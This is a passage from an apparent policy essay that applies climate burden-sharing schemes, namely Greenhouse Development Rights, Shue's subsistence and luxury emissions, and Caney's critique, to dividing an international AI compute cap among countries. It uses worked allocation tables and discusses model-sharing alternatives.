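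Equality between the United States and China might be easier to agree on. On the ten-year straight line, China's share passes the American share during the ninth year, when each has about 15 percent. After that, the American share falls to less than a quarter of China's. An American government could plausibly accept the path until parity and then refuse to continue, which would leave India and Nigeria without the equal shares they had agreed to.

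## Greenhouse Development Rights: capacity and responsibility

Paul Baer, Tom Athanasiou, Sivan Kartha and Eric Kemp-Benedict, who designed Greenhouse Development Rights, used to support contraction and convergence. Baer and Athanasiou came from EcoEquity, a small American group that works on climate fairness, and Kartha and Kemp-Benedict from the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI). In *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework* (2008), they object that equal shares ignore what rich countries gained from decades of unrestricted emissions. Equal shares also treat all high emitters alike, although some, such as Russia, are fairly poor.

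They also thought the carbon budget had become too small for equal shares to help the poor. Even if industrialised countries cut their emissions by 90 percent by 2050, emissions in developing countries would have to peak before 2020 and then fall by nearly 6 percent a year, while most people there were still poor. The designers therefore divided the work of cutting emissions to meet the budget, instead of the budget, and based each country's share of that work on its wealth and past emissions.

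### The responsibility-capacity index

The calculation starts from a development threshold, an income below which nobody has to contribute. The economist Lant Pritchett estimated that people typically reach acceptable levels of schooling and other basic goals at about $16 a day. Baer and colleagues add 25 percent to get a threshold of about $7,500 a year per person. This is in 2005 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries, or roughly $12,000 today. About 70 percent of the world's people were below the threshold, and they had caused about 15 percent of past emissions.

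A country's capacity is the total income its people earn above the threshold, counted person by person, so someone who earns $30,000 adds $22,500. Baer and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary countries, each with a million people and an average income of $5,000. In Fairland everyone earns $5,000, which is below the threshold, so the country has no capacity. In Unfairland 99 percent of people earn $1,000 and the other 10,000 earn $401,000 each, which by our arithmetic gives a capacity of $3.9 billion out of a national income of $5 billion.

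*Greenhouse Development Rights* (2009), a later article on the scheme, criticises rival proposals for ignoring inequality within countries. Critics of equal shares made a similar complaint, using the example of a billionaire in Mumbai and a poor family in Mississippi. The scheme counts the billionaire when calculating India's obligation but leaves a family below the threshold out of America's.

A country's responsibility is the carbon dioxide it has emitted from fossil fuels since 1990, minus the emissions from consumption below the threshold. Baer and colleagues chose 1990 because the IPCC's first report made the danger widely known that year, though they accept that an earlier date is defensible. They assume that emissions within a country are proportional to income, so the fraction of its emissions that counts each year equals the fraction of its income above the threshold. They projected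 that this fraction would be 86 percent in the United States and 17 percent in India in 2020.

Baer and colleagues express both quantities as shares of the world total and combine them in the responsibility-capacity index (RCI):

RCI = *a* × *R* + *b* × *C*

Here *R* is responsibility, *C* is capacity, and the weights *a* and *b* add up to 1. Baer and colleagues set both weights at 0.5, so the American index for 2010 is the average of 36.4 percent and 29.7 percent, or 33.1 percent. The table gives their results for some other countries.

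| | Population | Capacity | Responsibility | RCI, 2010 | RCI, projected for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.5% | 29.7% | 36.4% | 33.1% | 25.5% |
| European Union | 7.3% | 28.8% | 22.6% | 25.7% | 19.6% |
| Japan | 1.9% | 8.3% | 7.3% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| China | 19.7% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| India | 17.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Nigeria | 2.3% | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.07% |

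China's share nearly triples in twenty years because many more Chinese people are projected to cross the threshold. The UN climate convention, by contrast, uses a fixed list from the early 1990s to determine which countries must lead. South Korea and Singapore are not on that list, although they are far richer than some countries that are.

The designers have since turned the method into an online tool, SEI's *Climate Equity Reference Calculator*. Users choose the weights, the start date for past emissions and how steeply obligations rise with income, so there is no single correct result. The Climate Equity Reference Project's *About the Climate Equity Reference Calculator* explains that each choice applies to every country. The project calculates a new index for each country in each year. Friends of the Earth and a partner group built a map using one set of choices, which Greenhouse Development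 Rights' *Climatefairshares.org* (2014) calls a "high equity" profile. This profile keeps the equal weights but counts emissions from 1850 and adds a luxury threshold of $50,000.

### From the index to an entitlement

Let *W* be the world's baseline, *W*ᵢ one country's baseline and *B* the cap. The world has to give up *W* − *B*, and each country gives up its RCI share of that gap:

*E*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ − RCIᵢ × (*W* − *B*)

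The entitlements add up to *B*, because the baselines add up to *W* and the index shares to 100 percent.

In the 2008 projections, the world had to cut 3.7 billion tonnes of carbon in 2020. The United States' share was about 1,080 million tonnes from a baseline of 1,640 million, leaving an entitlement of 560 million. The European Union's entitlement fell below zero around 2022. Baer and colleagues intended this, because Europe would then have to pay for reductions in places like India, whose own obligation was only about 40 million tonnes.

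Suppose the world would use 100 units of compute a year without a limit, 75 of them in the United States, and a treaty caps the total at 50. The other baselines are the present compute shares used above, including the assumed 1 percent for India and zero for Nigeria. With an index of 33.1 percent, the United States gives up 16.5 of the 50 units to be cut and keeps 58.5, which is more than the cap.

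The total still comes to 50 because other entitlements are negative. The European Union has a baseline of 5 and an obligation of 12.8, so it ends at −7.8. (The 2008 figures include Britain; without it, the result is about −6.) The EU would have to buy allowances before it could run any chips, and only the United States would have many to sell. The scheme moves money from rich countries to poor ones in climate policy, but here it would move money from countries with few chips to the country with the most.

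The difference comes from comparing a country's part of the index with its part of the baseline. If *s* is the country's share of the baseline, its share of the cap is

*s* + (*s* − RCI) × (*W* − *B*) / *B*

In 2010 the United States emitted about 17 percent of the world's carbon dioxide and had 33 percent of the responsibility and capacity index. Because its share of emissions was smaller than its share of the index, its share of the emissions budget fell as the cap tightened. With 75 percent of compute, its share exceeds its share of the index, so a tighter cap gives it a larger share of the compute budget. By our own arithmetic, if the world would otherwise use 100 units of compute, the United States would receive twice the cap at 25 units and four and a half times the cap at 10 units.

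Using more recent incomes would not help. Under the shares Baer and colleagues projected for 2030, the United States would keep 62 units and China would fall to −2.6. India, with a baseline of 1 and an obligation of 1.15, would also end slightly below zero.

### What responsibility could mean for AI

An AI treaty could keep the Greenhouse Development Rights measure of capacity, since income measures the ability to pay for almost anything. Negotiators would need a new measure of responsibility, because the existing one is based on carbon emissions.

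Past training compute is the closest equivalent to past emissions. Baer and colleagues say emissions wrong other people in two ways, by using up the atmosphere's limited capacity and by causing harm. Past compute does not use up a yearly budget, so what American laboratories trained in 2024 does not reduce the budget for 2030. It may still cause harm through the models it produced. A developer can delete a model more easily than anyone can remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, but a published model may remain in use for years. Some past work also made AI safer, and a laboratory that published a good method for testing models could fairly ask for credit, which a count of FLOP would not give it.

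The start date would matter far less for compute than it does for carbon. Negotiators might choose 2023, when the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. If compute has grown 2.2-fold a year, which is Europe 2031's estimate of the present rate, the last three years account for about 91 percent of all the compute ever used, so an earlier date would change the shares very little. For carbon, moving the date from 1990 to 1850 adds more than a century of emissions that came mostly from today's rich countries.

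For the same reason, shares of past compute are probably close to shares of present compute. In the table, we assume they are equal and recompute the worked case. We calculated all the entitlements ourselves, in units out of a cap of 50, and the columns add up apart from rounding.

| | Baseline | Entitlement, responsibility as past emissions | Entitlement, responsibility as past compute |
|---|---|---|---|
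| United States | 75 | 58.5 | 48.8 |
| European Union | 5 | −7.8 | −3.4 |
| China | 5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| India | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Nigeria | 0 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| All others | 14 | −3.6 | 1.8 |

The American index rises to 52 percent, but the United States still keeps almost the whole cap. Even if the index counted only responsibility, the United States would make 75 percent of the cuts and keep 37.5 units, or 75 percent of the cap, the same as under grandfathering. Any weight on capacity leaves it with more, because its share of the world's capacity is much smaller than its share of the world's chips.

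Negotiators could instead count incidents, such as cyberattacks that AI systems carried out or frauds that they made possible, which would measure harm more directly. But even if 90 percent of recorded incidents involved American systems, the American index would be 60 percent and the United States would keep 45 units. The records would also be unreliable, because a country that investigated its companies and published its findings would be assigned more responsibility than one that hid its failures. And since the treaty is meant to prevent a catastrophe, negotiators would have to infer responsibility for something that has not happened from a list of smaller incidents.

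Profits would measure who has gained from AI, on the view that those who benefit from a danger should pay for it. But profits are hard to locate. A laboratory that spends heavily on its next model can report losses for years while its chip supplier earns a great deal, and multinational companies have long chosen which country to report their profits in. Capacity already includes personal income from dividends and high salaries, so a profit measure would partly count the same money twice.

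Each of these measures also requires assigning companies to countries. Baer and colleagues ask whether a person's past emissions should count toward his new country when he emigrates, and the AI version of this problem is easier to exploit. If responsibility depended on where a company has its headquarters, an American laboratory could move its headquarters abroad and reduce the responsibility assigned to the United States. If it depended on where the data centre is, companies could train their largest models abroad and have the compute counted against the host country.

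### The exemption for people on low incomes

The capacity exemption for low incomes applies easily to AI. If a farmer who earns $1,000 a year should not have to pay for solar panels, she should not have to pay for data-centre inspectors either.

The income threshold works badly for measuring responsibility. Baer and colleagues exempt emissions below the threshold because people produce them by cooking, heating and growing food. They assume that emissions follow income, and 14 percent of American income lies below the threshold. The same method would therefore count 14 percent of American AI training as subsistence, although companies do not train models to meet basic needs. Protecting basic uses of compute would require a test of what the compute is for.

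The exemption is also worth much less to a poor country under a compute cap than under a carbon cap. Indians burn coal and drive cars, so sparing India deep carbon cuts protects things that people there already do. In the worked case, an equal percentage cut for everyone would take half a unit of compute from India and the original index takes a quarter, so the exemption saves India a quarter of a unit out of a cap of 50. It saves Nigeria nothing, because Nigeria has no compute to cut.

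A treaty should not extend the exemption to safety rules, because a dangerous training run is no safer in a poor country. This fits the original scheme, in which Baer and colleagues expected large emissions reductions inside India and China, and the exemption decided only who paid for them.

### Why latecomers gain so little

No country's index can fall below zero, so no country can receive more than its baseline. Even if negotiators gave the United States an index of 100 percent, it would make all 50 units of cuts and keep 25 units, half of the cap. India would keep its baseline of 1 unit, and Nigeria would receive nothing. Equal shares per person would give India 9 units and Nigeria 1.5.

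This limit caused few problems in climate policy because poor countries' baselines were large and growing. Baer and colleagues took their baselines from the International Energy Agency's 2007 projections, which included decades of growth in energy use in China and India. AI forecasts include no such growth for most latecomers. Under Europe 2031's forecast for 2031, the American baseline would still be about 70 units, and the United States would keep 53.5 under the original index.

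Climate research has a similar problem. Robiou du Pont (2023) notes in *Effects of emissions allocations and ambition assessments immediately based on equity* that most studies of fair shares start each country's emissions pathway from its current emissions, not from an equitable level. These studies phase in equity gradually, which benefits high emitters in the meantime. The baseline in Greenhouse Development Rights is more generous to growing countries because it uses projected emissions, but those projections still reflect the course each country was already on.

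Baselines are also easy to inflate. If the United States claimed it would have built 84 units instead of 75, the gap would grow by 9. The United States would bear a third of the increase and keep about 6 extra units, while Europe's entitlement would fall by another 2.3. Poor countries could gain even more from exaggeration, because they would bear almost none of the increase.

Baer and colleagues expected a lot of gaming over baselines. They argued that governments always judge a proposal against what they would have done anyway, so it is better to publish those assumptions and examine them openly. That is a fair defence where forecasters mostly agree, but forecasts of AI growth vary widely. Over four years, growth of 2.2-fold a year multiplies compute by 23, while fourfold growth multiplies it by 256. A government could choose either rate and cite respectable experts who support it.

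### Possible repairs

Negotiators could give latecomers a counterfactual baseline, meaning what they would have built with a fair chance. China has the clearest case, because a baseline is supposed to show what a country would do without limits, and American export controls have kept China from buying the best chips. If China's baseline without controls were 25 units instead of 5 (an illustrative figure), the world baseline would be 120 and the gap 70. The permitted total would still be 50. China would receive 21 units and the United States 52, while Europe would fall to −13.

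India and Nigeria can't point to a single policy that held them back to the same degree, so negotiators would need a general rule. One option is to raise every country below the world average per person to its population share of the original 100 units and leave the United States at 75. The baselines then total 171 units, and the gap is 121. The table gives our results.

| | Adjusted baseline | Entitlement, responsibility as past emissions | Entitlement, responsibility as past compute |
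|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75 | 35.0 | 11.7 |
| European Union | 5.5 | −25.6 | −14.9 |
| China | 17 | 10.3 | 10.5 |
| India | 18 | 17.4 | 17.0 |
| Nigeria | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| All others | 52.5 | 10.0 | 22.9 |

This helps the latecomers. India's entitlement rises from under 1 unit to 17, almost twice its equal per-person share. But a large part of the burden falls on Europe, which is rich and has few chips. On the emissions index, Europe would have to give up all its own compute and also owe just over five times what it now uses. The rule also depends on 71 units of computation that nobody would have performed. India could not use most of its allowances at first and would have to sell them, mainly to the United States and Europe, so in practice latecomers would receive money.

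Governments could directly pay countries that use less than their equal share per person, without relying on fictional baselines. Suppose every country halves its compute, which leaves the United States with 37.5 of the 50 units. Its equal share per person would be 2 units, so it would pay for the other 35.5. If the 50 units are the example budget of 10²⁷ FLOP, and an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the whole budget is worth about $840 million a year. The United States would owe about $600 million, and India would receive about $140 million, or ten cents per person.

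Payments that small would not compensate anyone for being left out. If the cap made permits a thousand times more valuable than the chip time, the United States would owe $600 billion a year, about 2 percent of its national output, and India would receive a large income. The payments would therefore be small under a loose cap, when permits are cheap, and could be large under a strict one. Even large payments would not satisfy a government that wanted compute to avoid depending on American systems. Using the RCI to decide who pays would make the arrangement less fair, because Europe would owe a quarter of the bill although it uses no more than its equal share.

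The index could also divide costs and leave compute to some other rule. Baer and colleagues proposed this themselves, as a way to finance a global climate fund. If the climate programme cost 1 percent of world income in 2020, or $944 billion, the United States would have paid $275 billion, China $98 billion and India $11 billion. WRI's *Climate Finance Calculator* (2024) follows the same approach and calculates contributions to climate finance from countries' capacity to pay and their emissions. (WRI is the World Resources Institute, whose ranking of India Agarwal and Narain had attacked.)

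Sharing costs needs no baseline, and no country's share can be negative. If inspections and defences against AI attacks cost $10 billion a year, the United States would pay $3.3 billion under the original index, the European Union $2.6 billion and Nigeria $4 million. Europeans could object that they would pay nearly as much as the country that built most of the systems. If responsibility is measured by past compute, the American share rises to $5.2 billion and the European share falls to $1.7 billion, which seems a much better fit. The rule would work equally well alongside a run ceiling, where governments must pay for inspectors but have no compute to divide.

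It fails if the fund also compensates the owners of idle chips. Suppose the whole $10 billion went to owners in proportion to the chips they held. The United States would pay at most $5.2 billion and receive $7.5 billion, while Europe would pay at least $1.7 billion and receive $500 million. Governments could avoid this by leaving each country to compensate its own companies outside the shared fund.

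## Subsistence uses and luxury uses of compute

Under Greenhouse Development Rights, people below an income threshold owe nothing. The philosopher Henry Shue had earlier proposed a test based on what people use their emissions for. In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), he argued that a treaty must not take away emissions that people need for a decent life in order to spare other people's luxuries. He treated the division of emissions as one of four questions of justice, along with who should pay to prevent warming, who should pay to cope with it, and how much wealth countries need before they can bargain fairly.

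### Shue's argument

Shue objected to cutting emissions wherever that costs least. Suppose a cap-and-trade scheme pushes the price of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide to $100. An airline passenger whose flight emits a tonne may pay the extra $100 without much thought. A farmer who earns $1,000 a year and emits half a tonne cooking on kerosene would have to pay another $50, and she might give up hot meals before the passenger gave up the flight. In a later paper, *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition*, Shue explains that he devised the distinction between subsistence and luxury emissions in 1992 so that such markets would not price people out of energy when they could afford only fossil fuels.

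The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Everyone has a right to the means of a minimally decent life.
2. For some people those means include burning fossil fuels, because they have no affordable alternative.
3. Other emissions serve wants that people could give up and still live decently.
4. Under a limited total, emissions for those wants leave less room for the emissions people need.
5. Cuts should therefore fall on luxuries first, even when cutting necessities would be cheaper.

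*Justifying subsistence emissions, past and present*, a commentary on Shue, suggests that the conclusion can be read as a minimum condition on any climate policy. Governments could then combine it with equal shares or any other scheme. *Emissions Sufficientarianism* (Duus-Otterstrom 2024) defends a much stricter view, that only subsistence emissions are morally permissible. The equivalent rule for AI would forbid nearly all the computation that companies now perform.

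### Standard difficulties

Philosophers disagree about where subsistence ends. Some count only what people need to survive in reasonable health, and others include whatever a decent life requires. A very poor person's bus ride to look for work counts under either view, but a long flight to a brother's wedding could count only under the second. "Luxury" is also too crude a word for everything above the line, since some activities, such as driving a child to school when there is a bus, are unnecessary but not frivolous.

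Substitutes can change which uses count as subsistence. If a village gets cheap solar power, it no longer needs to burn coal for light. So some philosophers say that people have a right to a decent life but no right to pollute. Shue now thinks that non-carbon energy can be made as affordable as fossil fuel, and he writes about subsistence and luxury energy rather than emissions.

A third difficulty is that some rich people live in poor countries, and a subsistence exemption for India should not cover a billionaire's private jet. But rich people also have to eat and heat their homes, so some of their emissions are subsistence emissions too. The exemption therefore has to apply to uses, not to countries or income groups.

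These uses need not be free for everyone. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who breaks into a stranger's cabin during a blizzard and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker was right to do it, but still owes the owner for the damage. A compute treaty could likewise guarantee a German hospital the right to run its diagnostic software but charge it for the permit, while giving a free permit to a clinic that could not pay.

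### Compute, a model or a service

People need compute only as a means to something else. For example, a patient needs a diagnosis, and a nurse may need a model's advice to give one, which takes compute both to train the model and to run it. A use of compute counts as subsistence only if there is no other reasonable way to meet the need at any of these stages.

The distinction between subsistence and luxury uses applies differently to training and inference. A litre of kerosene is used up cooking one family's dinner, but a trained model can serve any number of clinics without further training. A country therefore needs its own training run only if no model it can get will do the job, and then it needs only the smallest run that will. Inference is more like kerosene, because every answer uses up some compute.

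**A public clinic.** This is the strongest case. More nurses would often be better than a chatbot, but training them takes years. Suppose everyone in Nigeria had four consultations a year, each using 5,000 tokens on a model with 70 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, a consultation takes 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, less than a second on an H100. The whole country would need 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP a year, which about 21 H100s could perform at peak speed, or 210 at a more realistic 10 percent. If the example budget covered inference, this would be about 2 percent of Nigeria's equal share per person. The same service for everyone in the world would take 2.3 percent of the budget. (All these figures are our own arithmetic.)

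Subsistence emissions alone might exceed the remaining carbon budget. Under a compute cap, by contrast, protecting basic services would take a much smaller share of the budget, as long as the models give short answers. If each consultation used a hundred times as many tokens, as models that reason at length can, the world's clinics would need more than twice the entire compute budget.

**A small model for an under-served language.** India has over 1,200 spoken languages, and its government launched a translation platform called Bhashini in 2022. *How emerging economies are changing the AI race* (2026), an opinion article in The National, reports that Bhashini handles more than 300 million translations a month in 35 languages. A pensioner in the state of Odisha can file a complaint in Odia without struggling through Hindi forms. A clerk who spoke Odia could help just as well, but India cannot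 staff every office with clerks for every language.

The need here is for a public service, and adapting an existing model is usually enough to provide it. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on a further 10 billion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 11 days on one H100 at half speed (our own arithmetic). A run like this can be a subsistence use until somebody publishes a model that already handles the language well.

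A small run for crop or disease forecasting, using local rainfall or clinic records, could qualify as a subsistence use. A weather agency in another country could supply farmers with timely forecasts, but the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) warns that importing AI tools is not enough, because countries must adapt them to local conditions. The run would also have to help people in practice. Trials of farm advice programmes have often found that farmers learned more without reliably earning more, partly because they lacked credit or buyers for their crops.

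A frontier training run for a consumer assistant is a luxury in Shue's sense, however useful the assistant is. An older model can answer most of the medical questions people ask it. If the developer said that a larger model might find a cure for malaria, that would be a very good reason to permit the run. But any laboratory can promise cures, so treating the promise as a subsistence claim would exempt every frontier run. A treaty could judge such projects on their expected benefits without giving them the priority that Shue reserves for needs.

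A government might train a national model to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. In its report, the World Bank acknowledges that developing countries may depend on technologies they do not control. Financial Express' *AI leadership remains concentrated in THESE countries, says World Bank* summarises the report's advice to use several suppliers and keep the ability to switch, instead of pursuing complete "AI sovereignty". Shue's argument is about protecting people's vital interests, and a government's wish for prestige or bargaining power isn't one of them. Patients would have a vital interest at stake if a foreign supplier could shut down their hospitals. But a government could guard against that by running published models on its own chips, so the argument supports a claim to inference capacity more than a claim to a large training run.

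### What the cap proposals already exempt

Most proposed limits exempt small training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the thresholds, which differ by a factor of a thousand.

| Proposal | Oversight starts at | Ban starts at |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | None listed | 10²⁵ FLOP |
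| Miotti and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |

The language run above would use about a twentieth of even the lowest threshold. With 10²² FLOP, a developer could train a 1.7-billion-parameter model from scratch on a trillion tokens, far more text than exists in most under-served languages.

The controls in the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, would apply to a somewhat larger model. The European Commission gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. Under the MIRI draft, its developer would have to hand over the training code and give officials access to the data, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the training site. Under Aguirre's plan, the same run would be less than a hundredth of the size that must be reported. A government that wanted its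 own model would therefore care a great deal about which threshold the negotiators chose.

These exemptions depend on danger, not need. A hobbyist who trains a model to write dialogue for a game has the same freedom as a team working on Odia. Scher and colleagues would also let officials give special permission for activities they judge safe, including medical technology and self-driving cars, even for runs above the ban threshold. These permissions don't depend on need either, since few people need a self-driving car to live decently. The United States and China could each veto a permission.

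The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models, but its sixteen-H100 limit on unmonitored clusters applies to inference as well. Nigeria could use its 210 chips for clinics, but only under inspection. It could not avoid inspection by splitting the chips among fourteen buildings, because the draft forbids breaking up clusters to escape the rule.

The exemptions may also shrink. Under the plan in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an international agency could lower the computation limit to compensate for better algorithms. If the MIRI draft's lower threshold fell threefold a year, it would reach 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP after three years, and the Odia run would need approval. A team with the latest methods might still stay below the threshold, but teams in poor countries are less likely to have those methods.

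An aggregate budget would need another rule, because many exempt runs can add up. A thousand runs of 10²² FLOP would use 1 percent of the example budget. Governments could set aside a reserve of a few percent for small runs and basic services before dividing the rest. Nigeria would get more from this reserve than from Greenhouse Development Rights, which gives it nothing.

### What poorer countries lack

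Africa has about 1 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Hans India's *Great AI Divide*, although more than one in seven of the world's people live there. But computing capacity may not be the main limit on basic services. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) lists gaps in power, connectivity, skills and the quality of institutions. Nairametrics' *World Bank tells developing economies to stop chasing big AI models* (2026) quotes Indermit Gill, the bank's chief economist, as saying that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers to reap" AI's benefits.

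The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* reaches a similar conclusion based on public finances. Many developing countries' governments are deep in debt and have little money for AI industrial policy, but they could still make it easier for businesses to adopt the technology.

A service can fail for reasons unrelated to compute. The Center for Global Development cites 2023 figures showing that 63 percent of Africans owned a mobile phone but only 37 percent used the internet. A chatbot that worked by SMS could reach many of the phone owners who don't use the internet, and building one is technically simple. But phone companies charge so much that one SMS can cost as much as 58,775 messages of similar size sent over mobile data, and a larger compute allocation would not lower that price.

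This evidence supports a small guaranteed minimum of inference better than it supports large national shares. But it mostly concerns what would help people soon. Advice to adopt other countries' models also benefits the companies that sell them. India's government subsidises chip time for start-ups and researchers, and much of that use goes beyond basic needs. By our calculation, an equal share per person would let India run nearly 12,000 H100s at half speed. India could defend a claim to that much compute on grounds of equality or development, but hardly on grounds of subsistence.

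### If AI became a condition of taking part in the economy

What people need for a decent life depends partly on where they live. In a town without buses, a worker may need a car that she could do without in a city. If employers, banks and tax offices came to assume that everyone had an AI assistant, access to one could become a necessity in the same way.

Current use in poorer countries is far from that point. Chiang Rai Times' *AI Named Key Opportunity for Developing Nations* (2026) reports World Bank figures showing that 24 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025, compared with 4.7 percent in lower-middle-income countries. Use has probably grown since, but the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) counts 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

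Some writers expect AI to change how countries earn their income, which would matter more than whether people can use a chatbot. United Nations University's *Algorithm divide* argues that advantage in trade is moving from labour and manufacturing to data, algorithms and digital infrastructure, and that poor countries are therefore losing their usual route to growth. Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, assumes that robots will eventually drive growth and concludes that poor countries should try to own more of them. If Proenca is right, free access to a good model would not be enough for poor countries to catch up.

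Shue's argument would not automatically give those countries a right to robots or chips, because their people need an income, which payments from richer countries could provide. A government might reasonably doubt that the payments would continue once its workers had nothing to sell. It would then have a subsistence argument for owning productive machines, and for enough compute to run them.

Subsistence needs for compute could exceed a strict cap. If each person needed just one hour of H100 time a year to take part in the economy, the world would need about 2.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 29 times the example budget. Governments would have to raise the cap, find much more efficient models, or leave some people below a decent minimum. Under Plan A's looser limits there would be no conflict, because an hour for everyone would use less than a five-thousandth of a year's capacity of the 5 billion H100-equivalents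 allowed to the United States in 2032.

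## Sharing the right to train or sharing the results

A country could receive the right to train a model, or it could instead receive a copy of someone else's model, access to one, or a share of the revenue from models. Climate negotiators have no close equivalent to this choice, because the benefits of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide go mostly to the people who burn the fuel and use the power, while a single training run could serve everyone.

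### Rival and non-rival goods

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. A loaf of bread is rival, but a recipe isn't, since any number of people can bake from it at once. AI needs both rival and nonrival goods.

| | Rival? | Can the holder exclude others? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Yes |
| Inference | Yes | Yes |
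| Engineers' time | Yes | Yes |
| Permission to train, under an aggregate budget | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | No | Often |
| Model weights | No | Yes, until somebody publishes or steals them |
| Published methods | No | No |

Model weights are a model's parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model. Seventy billion weights at 16 bits each take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Copying them for a user in Lagos takes nothing away from a user in Texas. But a company can keep its weights on its own servers and sell the model's answers, so a training run that could serve everyone may serve only paying customers.

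### Why separate training shares look wasteful

Suppose Estonia trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for each of its 1.4 million people, or 12 minutes of H100 time. If everyone in the world used the same model, the training would take about an eighth of a second of H100 time per person. (The arithmetic in this section is our own.) Coal has no such economy of scale. A tonne burnt in India produces roughly as much electricity as a tonne burnt in America, so dividing a carbon budget among many countries doesn't greatly reduce the total electricity they can produce with it.

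Dividing a training budget among countries would waste much of it. If each of the UN's 193 members received an equal part of 10²⁷ FLOP and trained its own general-purpose model, the world would have 193 models that did much the same things. At the central estimate of algorithmic progress, sixfold a year, each would be about as good as a model that the whole budget could have produced three years earlier. People care about what they can do with AI, and a weaker local copy of an existing model adds very little to that. On this view, the world should train one model and share it.

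Some duplication in training is useful because two teams that use different methods are less likely to make the same mistake, and a second supplier limits what the first can charge. These reasons support having a few independent models, but not one for every country.

### Caney's case against dividing one good by itself

In *Just Emissions*, Caney (2012) makes a more general version of this argument about climate. He criticises what he calls the Method of Isolation, which applies a principle of justice to emission rights without considering trade, poverty, health or anything else. He prefers a Method of Integration, which starts from a general account of what people are owed. Caney is an egalitarian, but he thinks egalitarians should care about a person's total package of goods, so someone with fewer emission permits may have no complaint if she has more of other things.

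Caney considers some exceptions. We would not let a citizen trade her vote for a higher income, because equal votes express equal status. Governments sometimes hand out food stamps instead of cash because they worry about how people would spend the cash. He answers that the ability to emit has no such symbolic meaning, and that a government worried about people's choices would want to guarantee them energy, which it could do with solar panels.

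Caney's second challenge is that emission permits have value only because of what they allow people to do, and other things can often serve the same purpose. Suppose one person may emit a tonne of carbon dioxide and another only three-quarters of a tonne, but the government improves the second person's energy efficiency until both get the same energy. He finds it odd to call this unfair.

This challenge is stronger for training than for emissions, because a copy of a model's weights does exactly what the original does. A solar panel is an imperfect substitute for coal, since it produces no power at night, and somebody has to build one for every house.

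Caney instead proposes that negotiators first decide what justice requires in general and check that the natural world can support it. They would then work out the emissions this requires, consider substitutes for them, and leave a political process to choose among the remaining combinations. Caney argues that Greenhouse Development Rights fits the first three steps but ignores substitutes.

For AI, the procedure might start from a right to basic health care. It would then reach much the same result as Shue's argument. Each country would have a claim to inference and to a suitable model, but no claim to train its own as long as somebody lets it use one.

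### Replies to Caney

Torpman (2020), in *Isolationism and the equal per capita view*, defends equal emission shares against this criticism. He argues that people currently cannot get food and other basics without emitting. This reply works poorly for training, because people can live without training models.

Torpman also denies that concern for people's total package of goods justifies unequal emission permits. Governments could divide permits equally and use money to correct the remaining inequality. Otherwise they would have to find out what each person has and needs, and how well each can turn emissions into well-being. This is a good argument about emissions, but it assumes that equal division does no harm. Dividing the right to train equally itself destroys value, and the money would have to make up for that loss too.

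His third reply is practical. Governments will probably find it easier to agree on one issue at a time than on every question of global justice at once. Caney thinks the opposite is often true. He cites the ozone treaties, which, according to a study by Richard Benedick, succeeded only because negotiators combined limits on CFCs with technology transfer, financial help and the threat of trade restrictions. Caney seems right about AI. The United States would almost certainly reject a treaty that offered it only a 95 percent cut, but it might accept one that let it do more of the training in return for sharing the results.

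Caney himself identifies the main weakness of substitutes. An alternative energy source may be unreliable because a country depends on "supplies from an unpredictable country". He suggests that compensation can sometimes make up for a substitute's disadvantages. Whether a model supplied from abroad is a good enough substitute depends on who can take it away and what they could ask for in return for continued access.

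### Options and motives for sharing benefits

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and elsewhere have compared the ways of sharing the results. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, identify three things that leading countries and companies could share:

- the resources for building AI, such as compute, data, trained people and knowledge of methods
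- access to finished systems, through applications, paid interfaces or downloadable weights
- money, from company profits or taxes

They also describe three motives. Some people want to speed up growth in poorer countries. Others want those countries to have technological self-determination, the ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to their own values and interests. Leading states may want something in return, such as support for export controls, compliance with safety rules, or a larger market for their companies.

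These motives favour different forms of sharing. A poor family would probably get more from cash than from a government data centre, but cash from abroad does little for self-determination. A state that wants allies may prefer to offer access that it can later withdraw. An equal training share is one of the resources for building AI, so self-determination supports it most strongly. Dennis and colleagues ask whether AI resources should be "allocated per capita" but leave the question open.

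They warn that any such scheme may be unnecessary if markets spread AI anyway, or impossible if nobody will pay for it. It may also increase risk, conflict with the strategic aims of leading states, or become a tool of coercion. For example, a state could restrict exports that other countries could previously buy, then offer to relax the restrictions in return for concessions.

### Why a country might still want to train

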